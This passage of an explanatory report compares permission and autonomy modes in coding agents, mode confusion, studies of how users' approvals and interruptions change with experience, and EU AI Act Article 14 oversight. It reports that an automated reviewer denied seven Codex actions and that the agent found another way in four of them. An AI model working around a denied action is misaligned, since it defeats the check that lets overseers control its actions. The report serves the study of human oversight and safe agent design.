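| A prompt before most actions | Manual | Read-only sandbox, with approval on request |
| Free editing in the project, prompts for riskier steps | Accept edits | Ask for approval |
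| A model to review risky actions | Auto | Auto-review |
| No prompts, and refusal of anything not already allowed | Don't ask | A sandbox, with approvals set to "never" |
| Almost no restrictions | Bypass permissions | Full access |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes separate Codex settings for what the agent can reach, when it must ask for approval and who answers. The first setting controls agency, and the other two control autonomy. A user can therefore let Codex run without approval prompts but give it read-only access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls automatic review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who answers a request but not what the agent can reach. Each Claude Code mode sets both when the agent asks and who answers, and users can add a sandbox separately.

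The companies also recommend different starting points. Recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, advises starting most tasks with "Ask for approval", in which Codex edits files and runs routine commands by itself but asks before going online or working outside the workspace.

Trębacz and colleagues describe a case in which automated review moved the user almost all the way from approver to observer without changing what the agent could reach. In a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found another way in four of the denied cases, so only three reached a person.

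GitHub Copilot keeps the user more involved than Claude Code or Codex does. In Copilot's "assisted" mode, a model lets clearly safe requests through and sends all others to the user for approval (GitHub, 2026). The other two usually block doubtful actions first and leave the agent to find an alternative.

### Mode confusion

When people can choose a machine's mode, they can also be wrong about which mode it is in and act on that mistake. A well-known example is the 1992 crash of an Air Inter airliner near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. One likely explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed "−3.3" in one mode and "−33" in the other. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the descent rate.

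With a coding agent, a user who believes that prompts are on may give a loose instruction, expecting to correct it at the next prompt, which never comes. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code reveals several places where this could happen:

- The setting named "default" turns on Manual mode, which is no longer the mode that most sessions start in.
- "Don't ask" mode refuses actions that would need a prompt, but clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt allows them.
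- Shift+Tab normally changes the mode, but when a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan.
- A user who has enabled both auto and bypass modes passes through bypass on the way to auto.
- Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, but not in terminal sessions where bypass mode is available.

The documentation shows where confusion could arise but not how often it does. Some of these risks come from changes to the product, and changes to Codex create similar ones. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed an approval policy called "untrusted", so instructions from June no longer work if they recommend it.

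A display can prevent much of this confusion. Claude Code always shows the current mode in a status bar, with a pause symbol for Manual and plan modes and a double arrow for the others. But a mode's name is little help to users who have forgotten what the mode does. A label such as "Can edit and delete files here; asks before sending anything" would be clearer than "accept edits on".

Users should have to take a deliberate step to raise the level of autonomy, but be able to lower it with one key. Some of Claude Code's prompts combine approval with a change of mode, as in "Yes, and switch to auto mode". This is convenient, but a user who is thinking about one command may not notice that they have also decided about all the later ones. OpenAI's desktop app has a more cautious design. Enabling a new mode in the settings adds it to a menu without selecting it or changing existing chats.

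The interface also has to show mode changes that the user didn't choose. When Claude Code's check blocks too many actions, manual prompts return, and approving one puts the session back in auto mode. The interface should show both changes and the reason for each. The design also has to handle actions that are pending when the mode changes. If a user switches modes during a check, Claude Code discards the verdict unless the new mode would also have required it, so that an approval from the old mode can't let the action run.

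### How use changes with experience

The best evidence on how people change the level over time comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It drew on Claude Code sessions and on 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts.)

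The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were also attempting bigger tasks and trusting the agent more. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

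As tasks became more complex, people and Claude both stopped the work more often, but Claude's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude also sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table gives the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
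|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
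| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly half of Claude's stops were therefore level 3 consultations, and about a quarter were level 4 requests for approval or access. One product was running at both levels, often in the same session.

On the public interface, Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as involving a person, compared with 67% on complex ones. Across all calls, it classified 73% as involving a person and 0.8% as irreversible. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares involving a person may be lower.

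The study also covers only one company's models over a few months, and Claude Code users mostly write software, which is unusually easy to test and review. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users finding the setting.

The comparison by experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the start, so the figures don't prove that individuals changed as they gained experience.

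### Newer figures

Later data show people removing more prompts. By August, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The share who had written their own rules to allow commands was rising by about one percentage point a week. These figures measure something different from the February ones, so they can't extend the February trend line.

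The June analysis of 400,000 sessions measured decisions instead of prompts. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, so people who approve everything may still be directing the work.

The change of default in August also makes the February pattern a poor guide to new users. They now start in auto mode, without first spending weeks approving individual actions and learning what the agent tends to get wrong. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's prompt calls for them. A user who turns it on to avoid permission prompts may therefore also get fewer clarifying questions, although the two serve different purposes.

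### Better supervision or habituation

Anthropic interprets the February figures as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for moments when they are needed. Wu and colleagues' survey partly supports this interpretation, since 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task.

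The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Turns probably last longer when no prompts break them up, giving users more time to interrupt. Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections, and many had nothing to do with mistakes. The rise also seems larger or smaller depending on how it is described. The rate nearly doubled, but users still didn't interrupt about 91% of turns, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

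Habituation would also explain the rise in automatic approval. In Anthropic's trial, paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. If experienced users were replacing approval with better supervision, those who gave their agents more autonomy should also use more safeguards. Wu and colleagues looked for this in 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard and found no significant association.

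Frustration may matter as much as trust or fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues say that frequent prompts drive people to grant full access or set overly broad rules, and that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Someone who does this may be alert and just want a long job to finish.

The evidence best fits a mixed explanation. Experienced users probably get better at noticing that an agent is heading in the wrong direction, because this is visible in its output and wastes their time. There is little sign that they get better at noticing dangerous actions, which are rare and may leave no trace in the finished code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had intervened over a misunderstood task but only 34% over a risky command. Researchers could test this explanation by planting both kinds of error in agents' work and comparing how many new and experienced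 users catch.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The law can also limit the choice of level. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or determine access to public benefits. A coding agent would not normally be classed as high-risk.

Companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

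Article 14 doesn't define numbered levels or generally require a person to approve each action. For most uses of remote biometric identification, however, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This broadly matches Anthropic's advice to policymakers to ask whether people can effectively monitor and intervene, instead of requiring approval for everything. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from such rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports the same advice.

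A strict level 5 agent whose only control is an off-switch would probably not comply, because the overseers also need a way to override its output. An agent that works alone could comply if trained staff can see what it is doing and correct it, even if the customer who made the request can't.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as toys. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone, but an organisation that buys a recruitment agent now may still be using it when the rules take effect.
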